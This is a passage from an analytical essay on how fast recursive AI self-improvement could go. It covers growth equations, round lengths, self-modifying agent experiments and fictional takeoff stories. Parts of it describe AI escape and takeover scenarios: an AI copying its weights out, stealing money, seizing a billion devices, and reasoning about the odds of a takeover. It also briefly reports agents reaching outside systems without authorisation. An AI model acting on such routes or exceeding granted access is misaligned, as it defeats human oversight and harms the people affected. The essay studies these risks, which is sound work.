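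This matters for r because researchers have estimated it from years in which training runs were growing fast. From Gundlach's results, Cunningham and colleagues put algorithmic progress at a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale and 1.5 a year at small scale, or 1.3 doublings a year compared with 0.6. If the same research effort produces half as many doublings of efficiency once training runs stop growing, r falls by half. Even the highest central estimate, 1.9, would then drop to 0.95, just too low for acceleration to sustain itself. In the original example, r would fall from 1.2 to 0.6, and each doubling would take longer than the last. If the first takes a year, and r has fallen because β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, has doubled from 0.5 to 1, ten doublings take about 47 years instead of seven and a half.

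However, Epoch AI argues in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that some analyses of an intelligence explosion used figures for software progress that were too low. Cunningham and colleagues report that Epoch's own estimate is tenfold a year for all software improvements together, compared with the usual figure of threefold for pretraining alone. Using the tenfold figure would roughly double r and cancel out the halving, because a tenfold gain contains about twice as many doublings as a threefold one. Epoch considers the net effect unclear.

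Companies may also have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they were looking for them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a developer with a fixed stock of chips would look for algorithms that make better use of it, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. If so, progress at small scale may have been slow partly because few people worked on it. A takeoff would also start from the largest training runs of its day, and researchers may not yet have found the algorithms that work best at that size. Both points are plausible, but no one has measured how fast progress would be if a leading company stopped scaling up and put all its effort into using its existing chips better.

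### Getting more out of the same chips

In a talk at Anthropic in 2023, Davidson called the need for large experiments the strongest objection to the idea that AI could make software progress ten times faster, but he didn't think it was decisive. With abundant AI labour, a company could check every experiment for bugs before it starts, watch it as it runs, and stop it as soon as the answer is clear. It could spend weeks analysing each result, and plan all its experiments together instead of leaving each team to plan its own.

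AI companies do seem to waste some of their experimental compute. Denain and Wu note that experiments use chips less efficiently than final training runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. Suppose bugs spoil 30% of a company's experimental compute, and half of the remaining work could stop halfway. Fixing both problems would give the company 1.9 times as many useful results from the same chips, but only once. Choosing better experiments may help more, but that gain is also limited, because a yes/no result yields at most one bit of information. These savings would make research faster but wouldn't make it accelerate, because they raise k in the growth equation and don't change p.

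Smaller experiments could save far more computing power. Davidson notes that OpenAI predicted a GPT model's performance from runs that used 10,000 times less of it. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, the same chips can run 1,000 times as many tests. But Whitfill and Wu show that if this advantage stays constant, it too has no effect on whether an explosion occurs. For it to have an effect, AI researchers would have to keep learning to extrapolate from smaller and smaller runs.

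It is also easier to predict how a familiar method will perform at full size than to tell which of two methods will perform better there. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an algorithm could do worse in small tests and still be better in a large run. Their study suggests that small tests can still reveal such an algorithm if researchers compare how quickly each design improves with size. They detected the transformer's growing advantage this way with models of under 30 million parameters. But the comparison takes several runs for each idea, and small measurement errors compound when the trend is extended to larger runs. If an advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in computing power, it grows 32-fold over five such increases. Researchers who measured a factor of 1.6 instead of 2 would expect it to grow only about 10-fold.

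A more promising reply for those who expect acceleration is that better algorithms also let each experiment use less compute. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) notes that algorithmic progress has historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Because both inputs double, research effort doubles at any elasticity, and p returns to 1.1 in the example.

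This works if researchers can learn what they need from models of a given ability, which take less compute to train as algorithms improve. It fails if they have to test ideas on models almost as large as the largest one the company can train. As Whitfill and Wu point out, better algorithms then improve the experiments and the final training run in the same proportion, and the number of full-size experiments that fit on the company's chips doesn't change. A company could get around this by training smaller models of the same ability and running more copies of them, which would give it more AI workers but not more intelligent ones.

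Some improvements need almost no large experiments. Davidson lists better prompts, better scaffolding around the model, less precise arithmetic that lets it run more cheaply, and light additional training. He thinks many of these depend mainly on researchers' thinking. He reports that a single such improvement has often raised performance in some field more than five times as much training compute would, and sometimes more than twenty times as much would. AI labour could speed up this work even if the number of large experiments stayed fixed, though it is unclear how far such methods can take a model before it needs better training.

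## What a system can change about itself and how long each change takes

Better prompts and scaffolding, the software around the model, are among the quickest changes an AI system can make to itself, and they need few large experiments. A system that rewrites its scaffolding can finish a round of improvement in minutes, while one that needs a new chip factory has to wait years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives examples of generation time, the length of one round, that range from seconds for a new scaffold to decades for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips.

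| What changes | Rough length of one round | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Seconds to hours | Testing the new version |
| Weights, through fine-tuning (a short extra round of training) | Hours to weeks | Making examples, training and testing |
| A new model, trained from scratch | Months | Experiments, then a run on thousands of chips |
| Chip design | One to three years | Design, checking and manufacture |
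| Chip factories and manufacturing methods | Years to decades | Construction and new machinery |

The quick loops cover only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore predicts that they will soon run out of improvements if nothing else changes. A model that keeps redesigning its own scaffold might perform somewhat better, but the model itself would not change.

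### Programs that edit themselves and laboratories that train successors

At AI companies, AI systems write code, prepare data and run experiments, and some months later a training run produces a separate model that replaces them. This differs from the common picture of recursive self-improvement, in which a program rewrites its own code and keeps running. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts both as recursive improvement, as long as the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next.

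A program that edits its harness can start the next round at once, but its model limits how far it can get. A laboratory can replace the model, but has to wait for the slowest necessary step, which may be a person's decision. *CARE* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents, describes a classification of systems by whether people review every change, supervise an automatic process, or do not intervene. If a rewrite takes an hour and a reviewer needs a day to approve it, the round lasts 25 hours, and writing the change twice as fast saves only half an hour.

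In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes asking an AI system, as an ordinary user, to train the largest language model it could from scratch. The system did so after a single prompt, then tried out improvements, apparently with some success. The new model was far weaker than the system that made it, which didn't surprise Conitzer, given how little computing power an ordinary user gets. So AI can already carry out many of the steps in building a new model without help, but recursive self-improvement continues only if the successor is at least as good at AI research as its maker.

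### The Gödel machine

The most thorough kind of self-modification is only theoretical. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its code, what it knows about its surroundings, and its goal. One part of the code searches systematically through possible proofs. When it finds a proof that rewriting some of the code would serve the goal better than continuing to search, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace even the part that searches for proofs. The comparison with further searching stops the machine from accepting a small gain that would block a larger one later. Schmidhuber therefore showed that, given the axioms, every rewrite the machine makes is optimal.

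Proof is practical for some changes. A machine might prove that a new sorting routine returns the same lists as the old one in less time. But *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that in practice nobody can prove whether most changes to an AI system will help. For example, a tool for running tests sounds useful for a language model that writes software, but its effect depends on the model's training and the task, and it may cause the model to make more mistakes.

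In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), Schmidhuber claimed that if no rewrite is provably useful, people won't find one either. That claim is reasonable for rewrites that come with a proof, but engineers regularly find useful changes by testing them.

Practical systems sometimes accept changes that do harm. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) describes how a system can lose its early gains if it accepts every change that scores higher on a fixed set of tasks. Some harmful changes score higher by luck, and others because they suit those particular tasks.

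Suppose a system solves half of all tasks, and a change would lower this to 45%. If each version attempts 50 tasks, the worse one will score higher in roughly a quarter of comparisons. With 1,000 tasks, this happens about 1% of the time. But the larger test takes twenty times as much computation, so reliable results require either more chips or longer rounds.

### Chiang's compilers

In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that this kind of self-improvement soon stops. His example is a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. An optimising compiler also arranges those instructions so that the program runs faster.

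Suppose a programmer writes an optimising compiler and compiles it with an old, poor one. The new compiler produces fast programs but is itself slow. It can improve itself by compiling its own source code, which produces a version that also runs fast. If that version compiles the same source code again, the result is an identical copy. To improve it further, a programmer has to write better source code.

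Chiang's example depends on the compiler never changing its source code. It applies the same rules to the same text, so one pass is enough. An AI system that can write new source code could keep improving the compiler as long as it had new ideas. The example therefore doesn't show that self-improvement must stop after one round. It applies better to systems in which the part that produces the ideas never changes.

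Chiang also doubted that one human-level AI could achieve much alone. If it wrote a thousand lines of code a day, it would need more than a century to write Windows XP, a far easier task than designing a better AI. In his view, recursive self-improvement happens across a whole civilisation, as people build on one another's tools. *Until Its Time Comes*, a response that rejects his conclusion, mostly agrees with him about this.

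This is a good argument against a lone program that suddenly overtakes everyone else. It is weaker when a company can run a million copies of its AI. If the copies could divide the work perfectly, they would get through the same amount of code in about an hour. They couldn't divide it perfectly, but they could also use the tools that civilisation has already built.

### Programs that rewrite their own harness

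Researchers have tested self-modification mostly at the outermost layer, where each round requires few resources. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) wrote a short program, the improver, that prompts OpenAI's GPT-4 for better versions of a piece of code and returns the one with the highest score. They then ran the improver on its own code. They scored each new improver by how well it improved programs for a puzzle about patterns in strings of bits.

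Average performance started at about 61% and rose over one to three rounds. One improved version of the improver also beat the original on five other tasks, but the gains varied widely. Scores rose from 21% to 75% on a logic problem, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem of assigning facilities to locations. GPT-4 itself never changed, and there were too few rounds to show where the gains would have levelled off.

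The loop needed a good enough model to work. With the weaker GPT-3.5, average performance fell, and only 12% of runs gained 3% or more. The loop also needed a reliable test. In an early version, a program returned its answers in an unexpected format, and the test scored it at over 1,000% accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues ran a longer experiment with their Darwin Gödel Machine, which replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. The system started with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to work on software. In each round it picked an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent analysed its failures, chose a feature to add and rewrote its own code to produce a new agent. If the new agent could still edit software, it joined the archive.

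After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks with two rounds running at a time, so each round lasted about eight hours. The changes included better file-editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best.

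The language model and the rules for managing the archive stayed fixed. In a comparison run, Zhang and colleagues let agents improve but used the original agent to make every change. Gains tapered off quickly, which is some evidence that the better agents were also better at making improvements. The full system kept improving over the 80 rounds, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether it would have improved further in a longer run.

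Many of the gains carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the run, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench problems and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. A developer can therefore keep a good harness when a new model arrives, but can't make the same improvements again.

### Whether the improver gets better at improving

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding is also better at improving itself. An agent can be better at one without being better at the other, so developers of later systems have tried to select for self-improvement more directly. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one such system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores agents partly by their descendants' performance. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a system that can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

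*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review, reports two comparisons between original improvers and their updated versions. In the first, researchers froze the part of hyperagents that makes improvements and tested it in a new field, grading olympiad-level mathematics. The evolved version raised the score by 0.63, while the original did not raise it. In the second, the original and updated improvers of a system called SpecRSI worked on the same starting program. The original gained 5.7 percentage points and the updated one 6.9, about a fifth more, though the rule for updating the improver never changed.

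Both results support the idea of a self-reinforcing loop. But each compares an improved improver with the original, and acceleration requires the advantage to keep growing. If each new improver is a fifth better than the last but the remaining improvements become a third harder to find, each round yields less than the one before.

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this over more rounds in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. Their system, AIDE², rewrites the harness of an AI research agent and keeps a rewrite if the agent does better on tasks such as training small models and designing algorithms. Every agent gets the same budget, so a better grade can't come from a bigger budget. In eight days AIDE² tried 99 rewrites, about one every two hours, and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that the researchers' company, Weco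 AI, had developed over two years.

The final agent also matched or beat the company's agent on four tests that weren't used to choose the rewrites, including one on weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the original tasks. The rewrites changed how the agent searches for solutions and manages its memory. For example, the original agent put its full history into many of its prompts, while the final one used short summaries, which made typical prompts 7 to 50 times shorter and left money for more attempts. Srikanth and colleagues couldn't tell which changes brought the gains.

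The comparison with two years of human work is a little misleading, because the company's agent, not the new agents the loop produced, proposed all the rewrites during the main run. The language models, the grading and the rule for choosing the winner also stayed fixed.

Srikanth and colleagues then put the agent from step 47 in charge of making rewrites, in what they call an ignition test. They ran the loop three times with this agent and three times with the company's, for 50 steps each. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The self-improved agent got close to its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the company's agent, but the runs varied too much to draw a conclusion from this. The early plateau could mean that the self-improved agent worked faster, that the fixed models left little room for improvement, or both.

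### Changing the weights as well

A system that can also train its model has more room to improve, and some experiments in 2026 allowed this. In *RSI-Env* (2026), an agent answered 82% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, then changed its harness and reached 85%. The updated agent wrote 48 training examples, used them to train a new version of its model, and reached 88%. The improved system carried out the second improvement, but two steps are too few to show a trend.

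*RSI-Env* also reports that gains on the chosen test sometimes came with losses elsewhere. This fits another of Chiang's doubts, quoted in The Mac Observer's *The Singularity*, about how far anyone can optimise a system for every situation at once.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment in *CoEvoBench*, but they had one AI system try to improve another. They gave each of five leading models 24 hours, four chips and $100 of help from a teacher model to improve an agent built on a small language model. The models could change both the agent's harness and its weights. They worked on five kinds of task, including software repair and customer service, with three attempts at each.

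The best researcher, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, closed 83% of the gap between the starting agent and a reference system that combined a professionally trained version of the model with a good harness. In runs that improved the agent, the first new version typically accounted for about three quarters of the total gain. The longest run produced 16 versions, and only two of the later ones beat the previous best.

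These are clearly diminishing returns, but the weak starting agent may make the drop look steeper than it is. It solved only about 1% of tasks, partly because the untrained model often couldn't follow the required format, so fixing a few basic faults brought a large gain. The 24-hour limit also ruled out longer training, and none of the researchers used reinforcement learning. The researchers didn't change during the experiment, so it tests how well AI can do one part of a laboratory's work, not what happens when the improved model becomes the next researcher.

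Xiao and colleagues also found that changes at one layer can undo gains at another. In one of Astra's runs, training helped the agent solve five more tasks than the untrained model. After Astra revised the harness, the agent solved four fewer than the untrained model with the same trained weights, and Astra had to retrain them to get back to four more. Across 35 agents with newly trained weights, swapping the AI researcher's harness for the reference one cut the average score from 19.8% to 2.6%.

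A quick change to the harness doesn't always complete a round of self-modification, because the model's weights may also have to be updated. A ten-minute edit may then lead to several hours of training. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoided this delay by never training its model, which also meant it couldn't improve the model.

### AlphaEvolve and the deeper layers

Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, and it has helped Google improve its AI training and chips. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and a way to score the results. Language models then propose changes, the system runs and scores each new program, and the best ones become starting points for further changes.

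Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve sped up an important calculation in training its Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also produced a scheduling rule that recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide. It found unnecessary parts in a circuit for multiplying matrices, and Google included the simpler circuit in a forthcoming chip.

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so speeding up Gemini's training creates a weak feedback loop. Halving the training time would take about 70 successive cuts of 1%. Google reported separate successes rather than successive rounds of improvement, so readers can't tell from them whether the gains were levelling off.

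The models didn't learn during the search, and people chose the problems and the scoring. Making those choices can take far longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve in mathematics, found that experts spent many months adjusting their instructions and scoring before they got valid solutions. Faster searching doesn't shorten this work or the time the company needs to manufacture and install chips containing a new circuit, and the circuit has no effect on AI research until those chips are installed.

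### Why a minimum round length rules out infinity

The equation dA/dt = k × A^p assumes that every improvement takes effect at once. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* replaces this smooth growth with separate rounds, each of which takes time and adds a finite amount of ability. Ability can reach infinity by a given date only if infinitely many rounds fit before it. If every round takes at least a month, at most 120 fit into ten years, so the total gain is finite, however large the individual gains are.

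In the full result, ability reaches infinity in finite time exactly when the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Large gains can't make up for rounds that shrink too slowly. If the rounds last 1 year, 1/2 of a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, their length approaches zero, but the total time grows without limit: a thousand rounds take about 7.5 years and a million take about 14.4. If each round takes half as long as the last, the total time is finite, and a gain of one unit per round is enough to reach infinity.

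Growth can be very fast without meeting these conditions. Suppose ability starts at 2 and squares itself every three months. It reaches 65,536 after a year and a 78-digit number after two, but it is still finite on every date. The smooth equation makes ability infinite by some finite date whenever p is above 1, while the model with rounds does so only if the rounds also shrink quickly enough.

This makes growth rates harder to interpret. If ability rose by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the pattern could continue forever with ability remaining finite, even though the smooth equation might suggest that infinity was near. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report how long their rounds take, especially for training new models.

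The paper also describes how a takeoff might unfold if rounds have a minimum length. At first people do the research and ability grows exponentially. As AI takes over the research, the rounds get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds reach their minimum length, growth may settle into a new exponential, much faster than the first, and eventually it flattens as ability nears some ceiling.

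### Solomonoff's example with a floor

Solomonoff's example shows how much the minimum length of a round matters. His AI researchers double the speed of their own computers in rounds of 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on. Because the rounds have no minimum length, speed reaches infinity at the end of year 4.

Now suppose no round can take less than three months, roughly the time an advanced chip spends in the factory while machines build up its layers. The first four rounds take the same time as before and end after 3.75 years, with computers 16 times as fast as at the start. The fifth round would have taken six weeks but now takes three months, so at the end of year 4 the computers are 32 times as fast. After that, their speed doubles four times a year, a 16-fold increase each year.

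| Shortest possible round | Speed at the end of year 4 | Speed at the end of year 5 | Growth per year after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | infinite | – | – |
| 1 month | 64 times | 262,144 times | 4,096 times |
| 3 months | 32 times | 512 times | 16 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 16 times | 2 times |

A minimum round length keeps speed from becoming infinite, but most people would still find a takeoff with 16-fold yearly growth extremely sudden. If speed doubled every two years, a thousandfold gain would take 20 years. With a three-month minimum it takes five and a quarter, and the first two rounds account for three of those years.

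A real round would probably approach its minimum more gradually. Suppose the first round consists of 21 months of research, which speeds up with the computers, and three months of manufacturing, which doesn't. Manufacturing makes up an eighth of the first round but about 70% of the fifth, so a step that has little effect on the pace at first can later determine it. Five rounds then take about four years and eight months instead of four years.

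A software intelligence explosion wouldn't have to wait for new chips, so the length of training runs might set the minimum time for each round of improvement. If algorithms became ten times as efficient, a three-month run could produce a model of the same ability in nine days. A company could also keep the run at three months and train a more capable model. Shorter runs allow more rounds, but each round brings a smaller gain in capability. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* predicts that training times will eventually reach a floor, though nobody yet knows how short a useful run could become.

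## What stories of sudden takeoff assume

Fiction writers can make a round of AI self-improvement as short as the plot requires. Many people first encounter the idea of a takeoff in a novel or film, so they may absorb the story's assumptions about information access and self-modification without noticing.

Five well-known works come from science fiction. In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives control of its nuclear missiles to a sealed computer, which discovers a Soviet counterpart and demands to be connected to it. William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984) is about Wintermute, an AI barred from growing by law and by its own design. In Ted Chiang's story "Understand" (1991), a man takes a drug to repair brain damage, becomes far more intelligent than anyone else and starts to redesign his own thinking. In Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992),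 archaeologists revive a malevolent mind by following instructions in an ancient archive. In Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* (written in 1994), a computer learns from a folder of test data how to control matter.

Three more stories come from people writing about the risks of real AI. Max Tegmark opens his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a tale about Prometheus, an AI that a secret team keeps offline. In Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), an AI called Clippy escapes during a routine training run. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe the escape of an AI called Sable in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

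| Work | What the system can learn from | What it can change about itself | How long the rise takes | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Colossus* | Military data, then all that its Soviet counterpart knows | Joins with the other machine and orders people to build a new complex | Hours for new mathematics, longer for political control | Nothing |
| *Neuromancer* | Computer networks and the people it hires | Very little, until people remove the block | Long preparation, then a sudden merger with a second AI | The law and a built-in block, for a time |
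| "Understand" | Books, networks and close observation of himself | His way of thinking, but not the size of his brain | In steps, after doses of the drug | A rival with the same powers |
| Vinge | An archive five billion years old | Its software and machines, apart from hidden blind spots | About a year of building, then days | A device from the same archive |
| Williams | A library, a folder of test data, then experiments on matter | How it uses its chips, but not its built-in laws | Under a minute for the new physics | Perhaps its own breakdown, long afterwards |
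| *Life 3.0* | A stored copy of much of the internet | Its whole design | A day of redesign, then much longer to gain wealth and influence | Nothing, though the team keeps it offline |
| Gwern | The live internet | Its weights, its training method and finally a much larger successor | A day to escape, a week to the successor | Nothing |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Training data, the internet, and people who work for it | It puts off building a smarter successor | One night to form a plan, much longer to take over | Nothing |

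### An archive of finished answers

Vinge's villain gains power quickly because it does almost no research. Another civilisation did that work five billion years earlier, and the archaeologists' computers only have to follow the archive's "recipes". The rising difficulty of finding new ideas, β in the economists' equation, doesn't matter for ideas that are already written down. A real system could also advance quickly by copying, for example, a rival company's methods, but only to the rival's level.

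The computers the archaeologists brought are too weak to hold the mind, so they spend about a year adding new machines, following suggestions in the archive. The mind appears only in the last few days. When it breaks out, it undergoes, in Vinge's words, "more change than ten thousand years of a human civilization" in ten seconds. It then has to wait minutes and hours while it builds ships and communication systems.

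Vinge also separates having information from using it. The mind controls the humans' computers and can read everything, including its own code, but it doesn't know where to look. The humans' inventory shows that they loaded a data container onto a ship a hundred hours earlier, and the mind notices the entry only as the ship is escaping. Then it discovers blind spots that someone put in its code long ago.

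In Vinge's galaxy, how intelligent a machine or an animal can become depends on which zone it is in. According to the fans' guide *An Expert Review of A Fire Upon The Deep*, a second device from the archive eventually stops the villain by moving the boundaries between zones, so that the region around the villain can no longer support such a mind. This also sets back a substantial part of the galaxy's advanced civilisation, according to EBSCO's summary of the novel. The zones limit intelligence as a ceiling limits logistic growth, but in the novel someone can lower the limit.

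*Colossus* also relies on knowledge that already exists. Once connected, the two computers exchange mathematics, starting with simple arithmetic and soon going beyond what their makers know. Mathematics suits the story because a machine can check a proof without an experiment. But pooling two equal stores of data at most doubles the total, so if the machines keep advancing, they must be working out new results themselves. Their power over people comes from the missiles they controlled from the start.

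### One folder of data

Prime Intellect, the computer in Williams's novel, contains chips that signal to each other faster than light. It has a complete library of physics and has thought of six to ten theories that might explain the effect. It can't tell which is right, so it asks its maker, Lawrence, for the laboratory's test results.

This step is more plausible than it looks, because picking one of ten equally likely theories takes only about 3.3 bits of information, which a folder of good measurements could easily supply. Prime Intellect also has data on the effect it is trying to explain, whereas Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner had to work out general relativity from a falling apple.

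The next step is much weaker. In less than a minute, Prime Intellect derives a theory that also unifies the forces of nature and explains the origin of the universe. But measurements of a few electronic components could decide between two theories of the early universe only if the theories happened to predict different readings for those components.

Williams does have Prime Intellect run some experiments, and one goes wrong. It moves a briefcase into the air but forgets to hold it up, and the briefcase falls half a metre. The fall takes about a third of a second, so Prime Intellect loses almost no time. All its experiments are this quick because it performs them with the same chips it thinks with. An AI system that improves software is in a similar position, but one that studies cells needs separate laboratory equipment.

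In his notes on the novel, Williams says that he wanted to carry the "exponential curve of information access as far as possible", so he assumed that the universe is a computer. In his first outline, written in 1982, the step from faster-than-light signals to rewriting the universe took a couple of thousand years. He "compressed things a bit" when he wrote the novel. The same mechanism therefore produced a slow takeoff in the outline and a fast one in the novel, and the story's physics did not determine the speed.

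Williams calls his account of AI development unrealistic, and he doubts that a real takeoff would go as far as the one in his story. A very intelligent system might find physical effects that people have missed, but it can't use effects that don't exist. Williams calls this limit "modality starvation" and thinks real machines would very likely level off well below Prime Intellect's abilities.

### A week on a billion devices

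Gwern tried to write a story of fast takeoff that uses only known kinds of neural networks and known effects of scale. In it, a company trains an AI on a huge variety of tasks and gives it live internet access, because old copies of websites are poor training material. The AI comes to model itself on Clippy, a fictional AI that makes paperclips. It then breaks into a badly coded website and copies itself there. Over the next few days it steals cryptocurrency, rents computers, finds a flaw in the Linux operating system and takes over more than a billion devices. Within a week it has trained a successor a thousand times its size.

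The story is unusually explicit about bottlenecks. Clippy's stolen computers have slow connections, and exchanging the results of one round of training across the world takes several hours, so at first Clippy can't train a new model from scratch. It uses the computers to search for good plans instead, with diminishing returns. Ten times as much computing power raises its chance of winning a game from 50% to about 75%.

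Some of the steps can be checked with simple arithmetic. Clippy's weights fill 50 terabytes. Sending them takes more than four and a half days at one gigabit per second, but only a little over an hour at 100 gigabits. The escape therefore fits into one night if both ends have the connections of a modern data centre, which a neglected website is unlikely to have. Later, Clippy spends $50 million an hour on cloud computing. At $3 an hour for each chip, that would rent about 17 million chips at once, and all of them would have to be available on the same weekend.

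But Clippy gets its largest supply of hardware by stealing existing machines, which requires no new factories. This is a good reply to people who expect slow chip production to rule out a fast takeoff. If research runs in parallel as well as in the earlier example (λ = 0.6), ten thousand times as many chips would make it about 250 times as fast. That is an upper estimate for Clippy, since a phone on a home connection is much less useful for research than a chip in a data centre. The speedup would also happen only once, because Clippy can't take over the same devices twice.

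The rest of the speed comes from a new training method that finishes "decades of training" in days, a gain of more than a thousandfold. Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct a 3,360-fold gain from algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023, so Clippy makes most of a decade's progress in a few days. Clippy also correctly predicts, on its first attempt, how the method will perform at a thousand times the previous scale, even though small measurement errors compound over such a range.

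### Minds that can't rewrite everything

Leon, the man in "Understand", observes his own mind more closely than any of the AI characters do. He invents a language to think in and learns to direct mental processes that other people never notice. But his brain can barely support his expanded mind, so he looks for a way to connect it to computers. In effect, he can rewrite all of his software but is limited by his hardware. Thirty years later, in his essay on compilers, Chiang doubted that self-improvement would get far even in software.

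In *Neuromancer*, Wintermute can't merge with a second AI until someone speaks a certain word, and its makers designed it so that it can't know the word. It therefore spends the novel manipulating people who can get it. The story combines the two assumptions, since restricting what Wintermute knows also restricts how it can modify itself. The block fails because people remove it for their own reasons.

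Sable has a different reason for restraint. It could try to build a more intelligent successor, but it can't be sure that the successor would share its goals. Its makers have the same problem with Sable. Most growth equations leave out this restraint because they assume that a system will improve itself if it can.

Tegmark's Prometheus can redesign itself freely but has no live connection to the world. Its human team brings in data, sells what it makes and reports the results, so isolation slows it less than one might expect. This feedback still arrives only as fast as people and markets allow. Prometheus redesigns itself several times within a day, but takes far longer to turn the resulting ability into wealth and political influence.

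### Four shortcuts

These stories often assume that an AI understands whatever it reads. Prime Intellect arrives at a new physics by reading a folder, and Clippy reads every available research paper while it plans its attack. Both do best with brand-new ideas, where Forethought's "paradigm tax" would hold back a language model most. Vinge partly avoids this assumption, because his archaeologists can follow a recipe without understanding it.

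The second shortcut is to assume that experiments take no time. Clippy's successor learns to control a robot body within seconds. It also designs microscopic machines that work in the open air and can destroy humanity, though it has no laboratory in which to develop them. A system that has practised in many simulations might adapt quickly to a new body, but designing such machines requires knowledge of chemistry and living things that simulations alone are unlikely to provide. Yudkowsky and Soares handle this better, because Sable depends on people in laboratories for its biological work.

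Many fictional minds can also inspect and rewrite all of themselves. Prometheus is the clearest AI example. Vinge, Gibson, and Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this, and in Williams's story, Lawrence built laws into Prime Intellect that it can't remove. In practice, it is much easier to get permission to edit a system than to know what an edit will do, as Srikanth's and Xiao's teams both found in experiments.

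Finally, the AIs in these stories seldom lack hardware for long. Vinge's villain gets its first machines from human builders and then makes its own in seconds. In an extract from a sequel to Williams's novel, Prime Intellect still needs "a very large amount of physical silicon", but it can get it by rearranging matter. Chiang avoids this shortcut completely, while Tegmark avoids it at first, when his team has to earn money before it can buy more computing power.

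Several of these stories also assume that an isolated system gains access to the outside world. In 2026, AI agents being tested did reach outside systems without authorisation.

### Fictional evidence and good-story bias

Yudkowsky has warned against treating stories as evidence since at least 2003, when he named the fallacy in a talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*. The fallacy is drawing conclusions about the real world from statements invented for a story.

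Yudkowsky explained the problem with reasoning from fiction in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). A forecaster can assign probabilities to several outcomes and admit to not knowing the rest. A novelist has to choose one outcome at every point and fill it with detail. Readers then remember all those details under a short label, such as "*The Matrix*", and ask whether the future will be like that. Yudkowsky compares this to considering a claim that needs 100 bits of evidence without having the first 98, which are needed to single it out as worth discussing.

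Yudkowsky admits to making the mistake himself. In a discussion of whether connecting brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, someone mentioned a character in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* who had such a connection and wasn't very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware. Then he realised that the character wasn't real and that Vinge could have given him any abilities.

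Bostrom described a related problem, "good-story bias", in a 2002 paper on existential risks. If our sense of what is plausible comes from films and novels, we will overestimate the chance of events that make good stories. He suggested that films rarely show humankind suddenly going extinct without warning because it "wouldn't be much fun to watch", though he thought it might be much more likely than a war in which human heroes defeat an army of robots.

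This bias could distort beliefs about takeoff speed in both directions. There is no plot if everyone dies within a second, and hardly any if thousands of companies improve their systems a little every month for thirty years. A story works best when one machine crosses a clear line and people have days or weeks to respond. Many well-known stories of takeoff have this shape, and writers would have reason to choose it however likely or unlikely it was in reality. The agreement among these eight works isn't evidence about takeoff speed either, because a list of stories about sudden takeoffs leaves out stories about slow ones.

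Vivid detail makes a story of sudden takeoff seem more believable, even though each added event makes the story less likely. Suppose a takeover requires ten steps, such as escaping unnoticed and finding a flaw in Linux, and each has an 80% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is about 11%.

A good objection to this calculation is that a story shows only one route, while a capable system that failed at one step could try another way. If it had three independent ways to achieve each step, and each had an 80% chance of working, all ten steps would succeed about 92% of the time. So a hole in Gwern's plot is little evidence about whether some other plot would work. But the objection needs evidence, which a story can't supply, that the alternatives exist and that one failure wouldn't alert people and close off the others.

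### What a story can show that a model leaves out

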